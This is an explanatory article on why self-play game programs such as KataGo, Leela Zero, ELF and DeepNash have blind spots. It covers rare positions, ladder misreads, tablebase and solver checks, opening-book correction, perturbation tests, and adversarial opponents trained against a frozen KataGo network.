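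Regularisation didn't remove every weakness. The network gave even terrible moves a tiny probability, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash eventually blundered. Perolat and colleagues corrected this by removing very unlikely moves during later training and at play time. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, also searched successive versions for weaknesses, partly filling the role of exploiters in a league.

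### Superhuman play without a pool

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further with Ataraxos, another Stratego program trained by regularised self-play. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduces both. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It cost a few thousand dollars to train, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing for earlier industrial efforts cost millions.

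Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that didn't adapt to him, so the match was a modest test of exploitability as well as strength. A program trained over millions of games to beat Ataraxos would be a much harder test. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move, so its better result isn't due to regularisation alone.

Straka and colleagues trained a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. It trained only against the current version of itself, with a small reward for keeping its choices varied. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. For these games the program used a moving average of its network's weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights. Averaging weights resembles fictitious play,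 but it produces one new network instead of a mixture of complete strategies.

These results show that a program doesn't need a league to become superhuman, even with hidden information, but not that such a program is hard to exploit. A large study by Rudolph and colleagues, which Straka and colleagues cite, is more relevant to exploitability. It found that well-tuned self-play with a simple regulariser matched or beat PSRO and neural fictitious self-play on standard hidden-information games.

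### When is variety worth its cost?

When compute is limited, varied opponents can slow learning. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three ways of choosing training opponents in Big 2, a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Each program trained for 320,000 games on a laptop, then played 1,000 games against each of three simple rule-based opponents. An average player would win 25% of the games.

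| Opponents in training | Wins against random play | Wins against "Greedy" | Wins against "Smart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool with saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| "Smart" only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current version did best in every column, even against the opponent the third program had trained against throughout. But its lead over training against the pool is small. A gap of 1.4 points is about what chance alone could produce in 1,000 games, and each row comes from a single training run. With a second learning method, which estimates the value of moves from final scores, the lead was larger, roughly four to six points.

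Patwa suggests that the pool wasted games on mistakes the program had already learned to punish, which would fit the earlier point that one-sided games carry little information. The pool may also have done worse partly because it yielded fewer training examples per game. When the current version played all four seats, the program learned from every decision, but it learned nothing from the seats held by saved versions.

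Big 2 has four players, so the convergence results for two-player games don't apply, and results against three fixed opponents can't measure exploitability. The experiment doesn't show whether the pool would have made the program more robust, though Patwa thinks it might have with longer training.

Developers can check whether a run is cycling before they add a pool of opponents. They play the saved versions against each other and make a table *A* with a 1 wherever the row's version beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of *A*³ counts the cycles of length three that pass through each version. Each pairing needs enough games to keep chance results from looking like cycles. If the newest version beats all the others, it will probably learn little from playing them. If it loses to some of them, a pool is more likely to help, though the losses could also come from forgetting.

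The benefit of varied opponents also depends on how they differ. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, evolved opposing strategies for Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a chase between teams. The original method picked opponents that behaved differently. Anne and colleagues instead ran a tournament and picked opponents that produced different rankings of the other side's strategies, so a strategy that did well against one might do badly against another. This produced stronger and more varied strategies on both sides but required extra tournament games.

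A pool of KataGo's own past versions would probably not have exposed the weakness that its adversary found, because the adversary plays in a style that loses to amateurs, and ordinary self-play doesn't reward that. An exploiter is more likely to find such a weakness because it is rewarded for beating one opponent, even if it would lose to everyone else.

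## Why do self-play positions miss mistakes that people notice?

A self-play program trains only on positions that its own play reaches. If a certain kind of position never comes up in its games, the program gets no examples of it, however many games it plays. People study other positions and read them differently, so amateurs sometimes see immediately what a superhuman program overlooks.

### Once in 100 million games

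Suppose a position arises only after four particular moves, and the program chooses each of them 1% of the time. The chance that a game contains all four is

$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million games. A run of 10 million games has a 90% chance of never reaching the position. KataGo's main run in 2019, which lasted 4.2 million games according to Wu, would have missed it with a probability of 96%. Even the 106 million games that volunteers had contributed by autumn 2026 would miss it about a third of the time.

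Reaching the position once would hardly help. The 2019 run produced 241 million training positions, about 57 per game, so one game would add only one or two relevant examples to that total. The search also has to find the right move when the position comes up. If the program plays *G* games, the position arises in a share *p* of them, and the search finds the right move in a share *q* of those, the number of useful examples is *G* × *p* × *q*. For example, if the position arises once in 10,000 games and the search finds the right move one time in 100, 10 million games produce ten useful examples.

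This arithmetic is too pessimistic because it treats every line as unique. The same tactic can appear in different corners, after different moves and with different stones around it. If 10,000 equally rare lines lead to it, it comes up once in 10,000 games, but the network benefits only if it treats those positions as alike. On the other hand, after move 30 AlphaGo Zero always played the move its search had visited most, so a move ranked second was never played.

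### Unsearched moves, unseen positions and wrong values

Sometimes the network could judge a move correctly, but the search doesn't look at it because its prior is too low, as in the earlier example of moves A and B. *Elf teaches us how to play the black hole vs LeelaZero* (Uberdude, 2018) describes a game between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. Someone had made ELF begin with an eccentric opening called the black hole, after which it rated its chances at 4%, but it won by 1.5 points. At one point ELF cut through a weakness in White's position, a move that Uberdude thought plenty of strong players could find. Leela Zero's analysis had given that move five visits, compared with 120,000 for its top choice. Once ELF played the move, Leela Zero quickly raised its estimate of Black's chances from 28% to 35%.

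Other errors occur in positions that self-play rarely or never produces. In *Beat Elf!*, Spight posted a position from an old Japanese game in which the master Honinbo Satsugen had found a move that ELF missed. Several amateurs found it too, one of them in about 30 seconds. Leela Zero spent 1.5 million visits on the position, only about 6,000 of them on the right move, and still ranked another move higher. After a user played the right move on the board, Leela Zero needed about 50,000 more visits to find that it worked. Spight attributes the miss to the position's rarity, because when a program that misses a move plays a slight variation of itself, the position has to occur in many games before either learns the move. That is plausible, though nobody counted how often such shapes occur in self-play. Problem 120 of the classic collection Igo Hatsuyoron is a more extreme case. Its shapes are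 so unusual that earlier programs missed many of its key moves, according to a blog post by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo.

A network can also misjudge a position that looks familiar. In *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), the user dhu163 describes a game that KataGo played against itself, in which White blundered, Black missed the resulting chance to kill a large white group, and Black then resigned. KataGo's analysis put White ahead by 30 to 50 points until dhu163 had played the line out to the end, and only then favoured Black. Groups struggling to live in a small space come up constantly in Go, so KataGo's training games had included many of them. The network probably judged this one by its resemblance to groups that survive. If this happened in a training game, the position right after White's blunder would be labelled as a win for White, although Black could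 have won from it.

Playing the right move on the board helps distinguish these causes. If the evaluation changes at once, as in the black hole game, the low prior was the main obstacle. If it stays wrong for tens of thousands of visits, the value network is also at fault, but the test doesn't show whether the network lacked examples or generalized wrongly from them.

### Winning in spite of the error

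Networks from the same run tend to share these errors, so neither exploits them in a match. Even an opponent that plays the right move may gain very little. If the position arises in one game out of 1,000 and that opponent wins all of those games instead of half, its overall score rises from 50% to 50.05%, a gain of about a third of an Elo point. Developers would need around four million test games to distinguish that gain from chance.

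Strong human opponents don't necessarily expose the errors either. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that an early version of the program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo. In some of these games, ELF's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, which they attribute to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't hold it. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

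### Reading a ladder

A ladder can be about 60 moves long, but a beginner reads it by following a single line, because each side has only one sensible move at every step.

A tree search, by contrast, divides its visits at every step. As Facebook AI Research (2019) explained when it released the retrained ELF, each correct move may be likely while the whole sequence is not. For a rough calculation, suppose that every position on the line uses up one visit, and that a fixed share of the remaining visits goes to the correct next move. A search of 1,600 visits then gets this far:

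| Share of visits on the correct move | Length of line reached |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85 moves |
| 90% | 48 moves |
| 80% | 25 moves |

If the ladder begins in a side variation that gets only 100 visits, a 90% share is enough for 22 moves. The search also has to solve the same ladder again in every other variation where it occurs, whereas a person reads it once and remembers the answer.

The network can shorten this work by recognising the winner a few steps into the ladder, or before it starts. To test how well ELF learned to do this, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders that an early version of the program had played on a public server. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections, and tested networks from throughout the training run of about 20 million games.

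ELF's networks generally made fewer ladder mistakes as training continued at a fixed learning rate, but they made more after each cut in the rate before recovering. Similar cuts added more than 200 Elo points in KataGo's 2020 run, so a change that improves overall strength may temporarily damage a particular skill. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits reduced ELF's mistakes but didn't eliminate them, even late in training. Tian and colleagues conclude that ELF never fully mastered ladders. Its error rate was presumably lower in ordinary games, since the test positions came from games in which a ladder had been decisive.

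Tian and colleagues suspect that ELF struggled with ladders because its network was convolutional. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so the effect of a distant stone has to pass through many layers. The researchers think that this kind of network memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general rule, and that each extra length of ladder probably needed extra training. The study didn't test another design, so this explanation remains a guess.

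A program that wrongly learns to avoid ladders in general also plays fewer of them out, so it has fewer examples from which to learn when they succeed. Users in MikeKyle's thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* reported that ELF had come to avoid ladders as dangerous, while Leela Zero tended to play as if they worked.

### Ladder inputs and bigger networks

The original AlphaGo received the result of a small ladder search as part of its input. DeepMind removed this from AlphaGo Zero, and ELF and Leela Zero also left it out. KataGo brought it back. According to Wu's paper, the network's input marks the stones that can be captured in a ladder, both in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier, as well as the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network therefore doesn't have to work out the result of a simple ladder already on the board. In a two-day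 test, a version without any of KataGo's Go-specific inputs and shortcuts was about 160 Elo points weaker, but that version lacked other inputs besides the ladder ones.

These inputs don't solve ladders that depend on a move nobody has played yet. xela's *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* discusses a ladder that fails unless White first cuts in a distant corner. Uberdude called this a standard technique that most good amateurs would find without much trouble. KataGo's policy network gave the cut a prior below 0.1%. Even with two steps of the ladder already on the board, the search began to examine the cut only after about 15,000 visits, and then judged it correctly. Wu explored the position with KataGo and found that White should play two steps of the ladder before cutting.

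More training doesn't always correct a mistake. sunshower's 2021 *KataGo Ladder Blindness* describes a position in which KataGo chose a losing move because it relied on a ladder that didn't work. The highest-rated network of the public run at the time still suggested this move after more than 500,000 visits. The public run had started from the final network of the previous run, which handled the ladder correctly. sunshower had waited several months to see whether training would correct the error, but the newest networks still made it.

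Wu replied in the thread that the program was misreading a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, which was "not exactly a blind spot". The example shows that a network can lose the ability to solve a particular position while its rating rises, but one position isn't enough to conclude that the later networks had become worse at ladders in general. Forgetting or a lower prior for one crucial reply could explain the loss, but nobody tested either explanation.

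Larger networks also have a mixed record. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela gave seven Leela Zero networks 2,000 visits on each of four ladder positions. The smallest, with five blocks, misplayed a ladder that worked. Networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks played that one correctly but misplayed a ladder that failed, because they stopped reading after a few steps. The 40-block network got everything right with almost no reading.

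Another user then tried a later Leela Zero network on a variation. Black placed a stone in the ladder's path, and White had to deal with the threat that the laddered stone would escape. Leela Zero's top choice was instead a reply near the new stone. Only three of its 1.3 million visits examined the escape. A 15-block KataGo network handled the position correctly in 252 visits. In xela's tests, the prior for starting the ladder had risen from 28% in the smallest network to 97% in the largest. A prior that high makes the search faster when the network is right, but leaves few visits for checking other moves if it is wrong.

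### What people do differently

Some players don't read ladders move by move. One user in MikeKyle's thread says that people apply the "rule of six", which holds that only stones within a diagonal band six points wide can affect the result, though Uberdude, a strong amateur, had never heard of it. Both the rule and move-by-move reading work for a ladder of any length, including one the player has never seen.

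Counting lets Go players judge some fights without reading out every line of play. When two groups can survive only by capturing each other, players compare their liberties. Five liberties can be filled in 120 different orders, but in a simple race the order doesn't matter, so one count replaces all of those lines. A Go program has to get the same answer from its network or from search. The forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* describes a game in which Leela Zero rated its chances as high as 90% and failed to detect the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with 10,000 visits.

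People also change their minds about a whole group once they have read one variation to the end. Wu wrote of the group dhu163 had found that search has surprisingly little power to correct a network's wrong first judgement, whereas people adjust theirs during the game. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so a discovery in one variation changes the averages along that variation, but the network will make the same mistake in the next one.

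People also notice mistakes by recognising shapes, not only by using rules and counting. Many of the people who solved Spight's puzzle recognised its shape, which is traditionally called "patting the raccoon's belly". One of them had first seen it in a problem book, had taken ages to solve it, and had used it in only one game since. Problem books contain many such positions because they are instructive rather than common, so a student can see in an afternoon a shape that might otherwise take years of play to come up. Old games and odd openings like the black hole also lead to positions that don't usually arise in self-play.

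Thousands of users look at games that no developer has time to check. dhu163, for example, found the killing move by accident while wondering why Black had resigned. It is hard to estimate from forum reports how often programs make these mistakes, because people post positions where the program was wrong but rarely those where it corrected them.

### The forum debate of 2018

In June 2018, Go players were already arguing about the cause in the thread on the black hole game. Spight asked whether Leela Zero's oversight came from self-play. A user called moha blamed the limited search in self-play games, arguing that if a search of 2,000 or 3,000 visits chooses the same move as the policy network alone, training reinforces the oversight, even when 100,000 visits would have found a better move.

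Spight said that Monte Carlo programs are guaranteed to find the best move given infinite time, though he joked that a blind spot could last for millennia. moha pointed out that the guarantee applies to searching one position forever, which never happens in self-play. Spight then suggested searching more during self-play, and Uberdude thought Leela Zero needed to explore more.

moha's mechanism is real, but an oversight doesn't have to last. In the same game Leela Zero's network 145 had needed almost 3,000 visits to prefer another of ELF's strong moves, and network 149 needed fewer than 1,000. Leela Zero was also training on some games that used ELF's network at the time, so the improvement may have come from outside its own self-play.

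Another user objected that people had worried about self-play plateaus until AlphaGo Zero "slaughtered all the top pros". AlphaGo Zero's published matches were actually against earlier versions of AlphaGo, but ELF's 20 wins are evidence that self-play doesn't have to level off below human strength. The wins don't refute moha's argument, because ELF was still misreading ladders when it won those games.

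More search during training would help with moves that need only slightly more visits to find. The move in Spight's puzzle needs far more. Leela Zero still didn't choose it after 1.5 million visits, more than 900 times the 1,600 per move that AlphaGo Zero used in training. Doubling the visits also roughly halves the number of games that can be played with the same computing power, so a rare position comes up about half as often.

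More randomness has the opposite strength. It helps most with moves that the program already considers plausible, and very little with long lines that it overlooks. If the program chose each of the four moves in the first example 2% of the time instead of 1%, the line would become 16 times as common. But random play includes all the legal moves. If a program picked 10% of its moves at random from 200 possibilities, each possibility would have a 0.05% chance of being picked this way. A line of four moves that the program never chose otherwise would then arise about once in 16 trillion games. The random mistakes would also decide some games and make the results less reliable as labels.

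## How are blind spots found by analysis and exact solutions?

Developers can find some blind spots by comparing a program's moves with proven answers or with the moves chosen by a longer search or another program. They can also make small changes to positions the program plays correctly, or collect the mistakes that users report. None of these methods requires training an opponent to attack the program. Proven answers exist only for small parts of chess and Go, and the other methods rely on assessments that can be wrong.

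### Chess endgames with known results

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Chess tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on more than 20 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque (2021), in the thesis behind the paper, also tested a sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network made mistakes in these shares of positions:

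| Visits per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With 1,600 visits, the program made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. The five-piece column covers a single endgame, which Haque chose partly because it contains very long wins, so the extra piece isn't the only reason for its higher error rates.

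Haque also grouped the positions by how many moves it takes to force checkmate. Without search, the network made more mistakes in groups with few positions, even when the win was short. This fits the idea that networks misjudge positions that are rare in their training. However, a position type that is rare in a tablebase may not be rare in self-play, and Haque left counting the training positions to future work.

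More visits sometimes made the program switch from a right move to a wrong one. In one pawn endgame, the policy network gave the winning pawn move a probability of 35.6% and a king move that only draws 34.8%. But the value network rated the position after the king move higher, so the search still chose the king move after 1,600 visits. The winning line is long, and the value network rated positions in it as won only after both sides had promoted a pawn to a queen. The search reached those positions after about 2,200 visits and chose the pawn move from 2,700 on.

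In a five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move when it searched with up to 36 visits, but a drawing move with 37 to 80,187 visits. The upper figure is about 100 times the 800 visits per move that it used in self-play. Longer searches rely more on the average value of the positions searched. If the value network overrates the positions after a bad move, a longer search can favour that move until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

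### Go endgames with known results

A Go board fills up during the game, so nobody can build a similar database of endings with few stones. Late in a game, though, safe stones may divide the board into areas that don't affect one another. The solver used by Husna and Müller works out each area separately and combines the results mathematically to find the best move on the whole board. It can solve endgames with more than 60 moves left.

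Husna and Müller started from 22 published puzzles in which White moves first and can win by half a point. They also used versions of the puzzles with safer boundaries between the areas, positions from perfectly played games, and simplified versions of one large puzzle. KataGo's strong network found a winning move this often, averaged over five runs:

| Test positions | Without search | With 100 visits |
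|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58% | 74% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 94% | 98% |
| 371 simplified positions | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the puzzles have only one or two.

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. A much weaker network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Small changes mean little, since one puzzle out of 22 is 4.5 percentage points. They also suspect that KataGo's choice in some of these positions depends partly on chance.

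In one puzzle with four winning moves, KataGo chose one of them after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in a deeper search. It gave high win rates to both winning and losing moves. In another puzzle, it did not find the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo estimated White's chance of winning that puzzle at 30–34%, although White wins with perfect play.

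KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 winning positions and lost 11 games. It used 500 visits per move according to the conference paper, but 100 according to the 2024 slides. A player with an accuracy of about 98% per move can still lose a won game, because one mistake is enough.

Many of the errors occurred in long corridors of empty points, where several moves were worth almost the same and KataGo chose a simple capture worth slightly less. Unlike a misread ladder, such errors wouldn't necessarily be visible to an amateur. A solver can find mistakes that no person would notice, but only in positions simple enough to solve. Even in Chomp and Connect Four, where Kong and colleagues had exact answers for any position, they tested only a small sample.

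### Looking for disagreement

When there is no exact answer, developers can compare the policy network's top move with the result of a longer search. In the four-piece positions checked against tablebases, Leela Chess Zero made 47,581 mistakes without search and 89 with a search of 1,600 visits, so this comparison would have flagged at least 99.8% of the network's mistakes. It would also have flagged harmless differences between two good moves. It misses positions where the network and the search choose the same wrong move, and those errors are the most likely to remain in actual games.

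Different programs may have different weaknesses. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs' networks without search. In won positions with a rook on each side, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.63% of cases and Leela's in 0.23%. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the error rates were 0.26% for Stockfish's network and 1.14% for Leela's.

Sorting the mistakes can also show what the misplayed positions have in common. In the queen-and-rook endgame, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions that Stockfish's network misplayed, but only 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues don't say how many positions both programs misplayed, so their results don't show how many errors a comparison of the two would miss. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that pretty much every Go program people could test misjudged chains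 that form a closed ring, so comparing those programs with each other would probably not have exposed the weakness.

Large swings in a program's evaluation during a game are another warning sign. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows a game in which KataGo rated its chances at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on move 250. The estimate rose above 99% four moves later and swung several more times before the opponent captured the group. A swing is normal after a real blunder, but more suspicious after an opponent's move that the search had predicted. If nobody tests a misjudged group, the evaluation may not swing at all.

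Developers can also play many games from one position and compare the results with the program's estimate. A contributor to the forum thread *Opening study with KataGo* proposes distrusting the estimate if the difference exceeds the margin of error, which is about five percentage points for 400 games with no draws. But if both sides overlook the same winning move, the results will agree with the wrong estimate, however many games they play.

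### How an opening book corrects itself

KataGo's opening books are large trees of analysed positions on small boards. According to KataGo's description of the method, each round of expansion has three steps:

1. The program selects the positions with the lowest cost, up to 64 at a time for the 7×7 books.
2. It searches each position while treating the moves already in the book as illegal, then adds the best move it finds.
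3. It bans the new move as well and runs a shorter search to update its estimates for the remaining moves.

On the 7×7 board, the main search used about 15,000 visits and the shorter one 7,500. Banning the search's top moves directs thousands of visits to moves it would otherwise hardly examine.

The cost of a position is the sum of the costs of the moves leading to it, plus an adjustment for the position itself. The costs depend on the moves' priors, their current win rates and scores, how many moves the book already covers, and rough measures of uncertainty. The book can therefore cover important lines deeply and still include unusual moves. KataGo's developers also adjusted some costs by hand to force deeper analysis of lines that earlier human studies had recommended.

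In outline, a position is worth as much as its best move:

$$V(s) = \max\left(r(s),\ \max_{a \in \text{book}} -V(s_a)\right)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the value for the player to move, *s*ₐ is the position after move *a*, and *r*(*s*) is the estimated value of the best move not yet in the book. The minus sign is there because the other player moves next.

Suppose the book rates a line as a draw, and further analysis finds that Black can win with move 11. White's move 10 therefore loses. If White had another move 10 that draws, the earlier evaluations stay the same. If not, White was already lost after Black's move 9 and needs a different move 8. Correcting an error deep in the book can therefore change the evaluation of the opening. An ordinary search would average the new result with all its earlier ones, so its estimate would change more slowly.

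The book also stores a position only once, even if it arises through different move orders or on a rotated or reflected board, so a correction applies to every line that leads to it.

On 7×7, the first five to seven moves of the main lines hardly changed, even as the book grew 50-fold. Most corrections affected side variations. For example, KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a line involving seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. KataGo misjudged the line in live analysis, but the expanding book corrected it.

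On the 8×8 Go board, some lines that looked drawn after millions of visits turned out to be losing. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that a few complicated fights can still mislead a search of that size. With fair compensation for White, perfect play ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a win rate far from 0%, 50% or 100% is a sign that the evaluation is uncertain. An estimated score that doesn't fit the win rate is another sign.

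### Is the 3-4 point a losing first move?

The 3-4 point is on the third line from one edge and the fourth line from a neighbouring edge. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* explains that earlier networks rated it poorly as Black's first move on a 9×9 board, but rated it playable after deep analysis. An earlier attempt at an opening book also failed to refute it, even with hundreds of millions of visits, because Black could survive by following a narrow line in which almost every move was forced.

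A network trained further on 9×9 positions then produced a different move for White, which now seems to give White a small win. The books still list four other first moves as likely draws with fair compensation: the centre and the 4-4, 4-5 and 3-5 points. Strong programs rarely open at the 3-5 point, but deeper analysis suggests it is as good as the others in theory.

The result for the 3-4 point isn't proven. In some variations, Black seems to draw under Japanese rules but lose under area scoring, which counts stones as well as surrounded points. The analysis also found other ways for White to win that don't seem to depend on the rules. In 2023, Wu said in *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!* that a deeper analysis might reverse the result. A 9×9 enthusiast replied in the same thread that White's tenth move was already familiar, but KataGo had found a combination they had missed.

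The failed first attempt shows the limit of expanding a book with the same network. Banning familiar moves makes the program search other moves, but the network still has to evaluate those moves as good at some point in the new lines. On 9×9, hundreds of millions of visits had not helped, but additional training did.

### What changed in the 2026 book?

The 9×9 books published in February 2026 are about 70% larger than the November 2024 versions. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the great majority of openings rated as draws stayed that way. The win rates of many inferior moves moved closer to 0% or 100%, which makes their evaluations more confident.

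Some evaluations switched completely between winning and losing, but apparently only in relatively deep positions. The announcement mentions no major opening that was confidently rated a draw and now loses. It describes one move, rated noticeably worse in the 2024 book, that now looks like a possible but fragile draw.

The announcement also suggests a way to find out why the two versions disagree. The version that gives Black the higher win rate chooses Black's moves, and the other chooses White's. Eventually the line reaches the tactic they judge differently. If both versions make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, so stable evaluations don't prove that the main lines are right.

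### Adding harmless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions that Go programs played correctly and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. They placed the stones inside existing territory, where a move usually gains nothing. Each added stone was allowed only if a strong version of KataGo, using 800 visits, estimated that it changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing.

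In the main test, an attack succeeded if the program then chose a move that lowered its chances by at least 50 points, even though its original move was still good. The judge might share the tested program's weakness, so Lan and colleagues also had the judge examine the best move from the original position.

Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average. Lan and colleagues searched backwards from the end of the game, because a move that gains something late usually gains something earlier too, so they could rule it out in the earlier positions as well. A quick check of the target network's output then removed more than 99% of the remaining candidates before they reached the slower judge. This search was usually more than 100 times faster than checking every position.

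They tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which they found a position that made KataGo choose a losing move:

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy network only) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A game counted if KataGo failed on even one of hundreds of thousands of altered positions, so the percentages don't measure how often KataGo goes wrong when someone adds a random harmless stone.

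Three amateurs checked 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of the examples. They could identify every wrong move the program made using only its policy network, but only 70% of those it made when it also searched. Some of the errors found this way are therefore not obvious blunders.

Many of the errors occurred partly because the networks relied too heavily on the latest moves. The added stones were the last moves in the record, so the networks gave too little weight to a more important fight. To reduce this effect, Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output for each position with its output for the same position after reordering the recent moves. The success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

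The main objection is that these positions are unrealistic, because the program would first have to pass or waste a move to reach one. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into such positions during a game. Fifty visits is also very little search for a serious game, and the attacks were much less successful at 50 visits than at 25.

People use Go programs to analyse any legal position, including ones that no strong player would reach. A program that understands a fight in general should ignore a pointless stone elsewhere on the board. The test can find such failures automatically, but it misses errors that the judge also makes and errors in positions that can't be reached by adding one or two stones.

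### Turning user reports into tests

Users often find errors by accident. The faulty ladder that sunshower reported came from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero, and sunshower posted the moves so others could repeat the analysis. A developer can collect such positions and run every new network on them. To make the results comparable, each entry needs the rules, the move history, the number of visits and a well-checked correct answer.

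Such a collection can show whether known errors persist, but not how often the program errs. It can also make a new network look better than it is. Suppose networks A and B each misjudge 1% of all positions and share half of their errors. On a test set made from A's errors, A would score 0% and B would score 50%, although they are equally accurate overall. Adding B's errors and a random sample of other positions would make the comparison fairer.

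A test set is also more useful if it includes positions that older networks played correctly. KataGo misread sunshower's ladder only after further training, so a test set made only from an older network's mistakes would have left it out.

Users report what they notice, so collections of reported mistakes contain dramatic captures more often than half-point endgame errors. They also overrepresent popular openings and unusual games that someone happened to analyse. Even a large collection may therefore contain little evidence about mistakes that are hard for people to recognise.

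lightvector replied to sunshower and offered to see whether the ladder could become a useful training sample. After a network has trained on a reported position, it may answer correctly there only because it has memorised the position. To test whether it has learned the tactic, developers need similar positions kept out of the training data.

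## How does a trained opponent find a blind spot?

Users can report only the mistakes they come across. To find others, researchers can train a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. The adversary has to reach the victim's weak positions through legal play. This avoids the objection to adding harmless stones, which is that the resulting positions wouldn't arise in a game.

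Wang and colleagues got the idea of training an opponent partly from a position one of them had built by hand. Black has several separate groups and wins by following a simple rule: if White plays between two of them, connect those two, and otherwise connect any two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because a single lapse in a long sequence is enough to lose. The team then trained programs to find such weaknesses in actual games.

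### A frozen victim

Wang and colleagues kept each victim's weights fixed during training. This makes the victim's replies part of the environment, like rolls of a die, and the best strategy in that environment is a best response to the victim. Training against a fixed victim can't go in circles, as it can when both programs are learning.

The adversary could only place stones or pass. Its search could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program can also run its network on any position.

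The adversary trained only on positions where it was to move, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Its network started with random weights, which encouraged the adversary to explore instead of becoming another strong Go player. The network was also small, with six blocks instead of the victim's 40, so each evaluation took almost 50 times less computation.

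A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, and it can learn little from results that are nearly all the same. But KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, so it can still learn from games it loses.

Wang and colleagues also raised the victim's strength in stages, which was possible because KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training. In the longer of their two main runs, the first victim was an early six-block network without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, a later network replaced the victim. After 11 networks, the victim began to search, with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. During this phase, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

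### Searching with the victim's replies

An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. It would therefore reject most traps, since a trap fails against the right answer. The adversary's search follows the usual selection rule on its own turns, but on the victim's turns it draws a move at random from the victim's policy network. In simplified form, the two searches value a position *s* with the victim to move as follows:

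$$V_{\text{ordinary}}(s) = \min_b V(s_b) \qquad V_{\text{adversary}}(s) = \sum_b p_{\text{victim}}(b)\, V(s_b)$$

Here *s*_b is the position after reply *b*, *V* is the value for the adversary, and *p* is the probability the victim's policy network assigns to *b*.

Suppose a trap works unless the victim finds one particular move. An ordinary search that finds this move values the trap at −1. If the victim's policy network gives the move a probability of 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the adversary sets the trap.

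This estimate is too high if the victim searches before moving. If its search finds the saving move 60% of the time, the trap is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations, so they trained with the version that leaves out the victim's search.

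The adversary lost some games because it simulated the victim without search, which takes less computation. It lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, and in five of those nine it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search in these five positions with a simulated victim that also searched, the adversary found a winning move every time. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of the positions, while one needed 100,000. Giving the adversary itself more than 600 visits didn't help.

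### Winning with a pass

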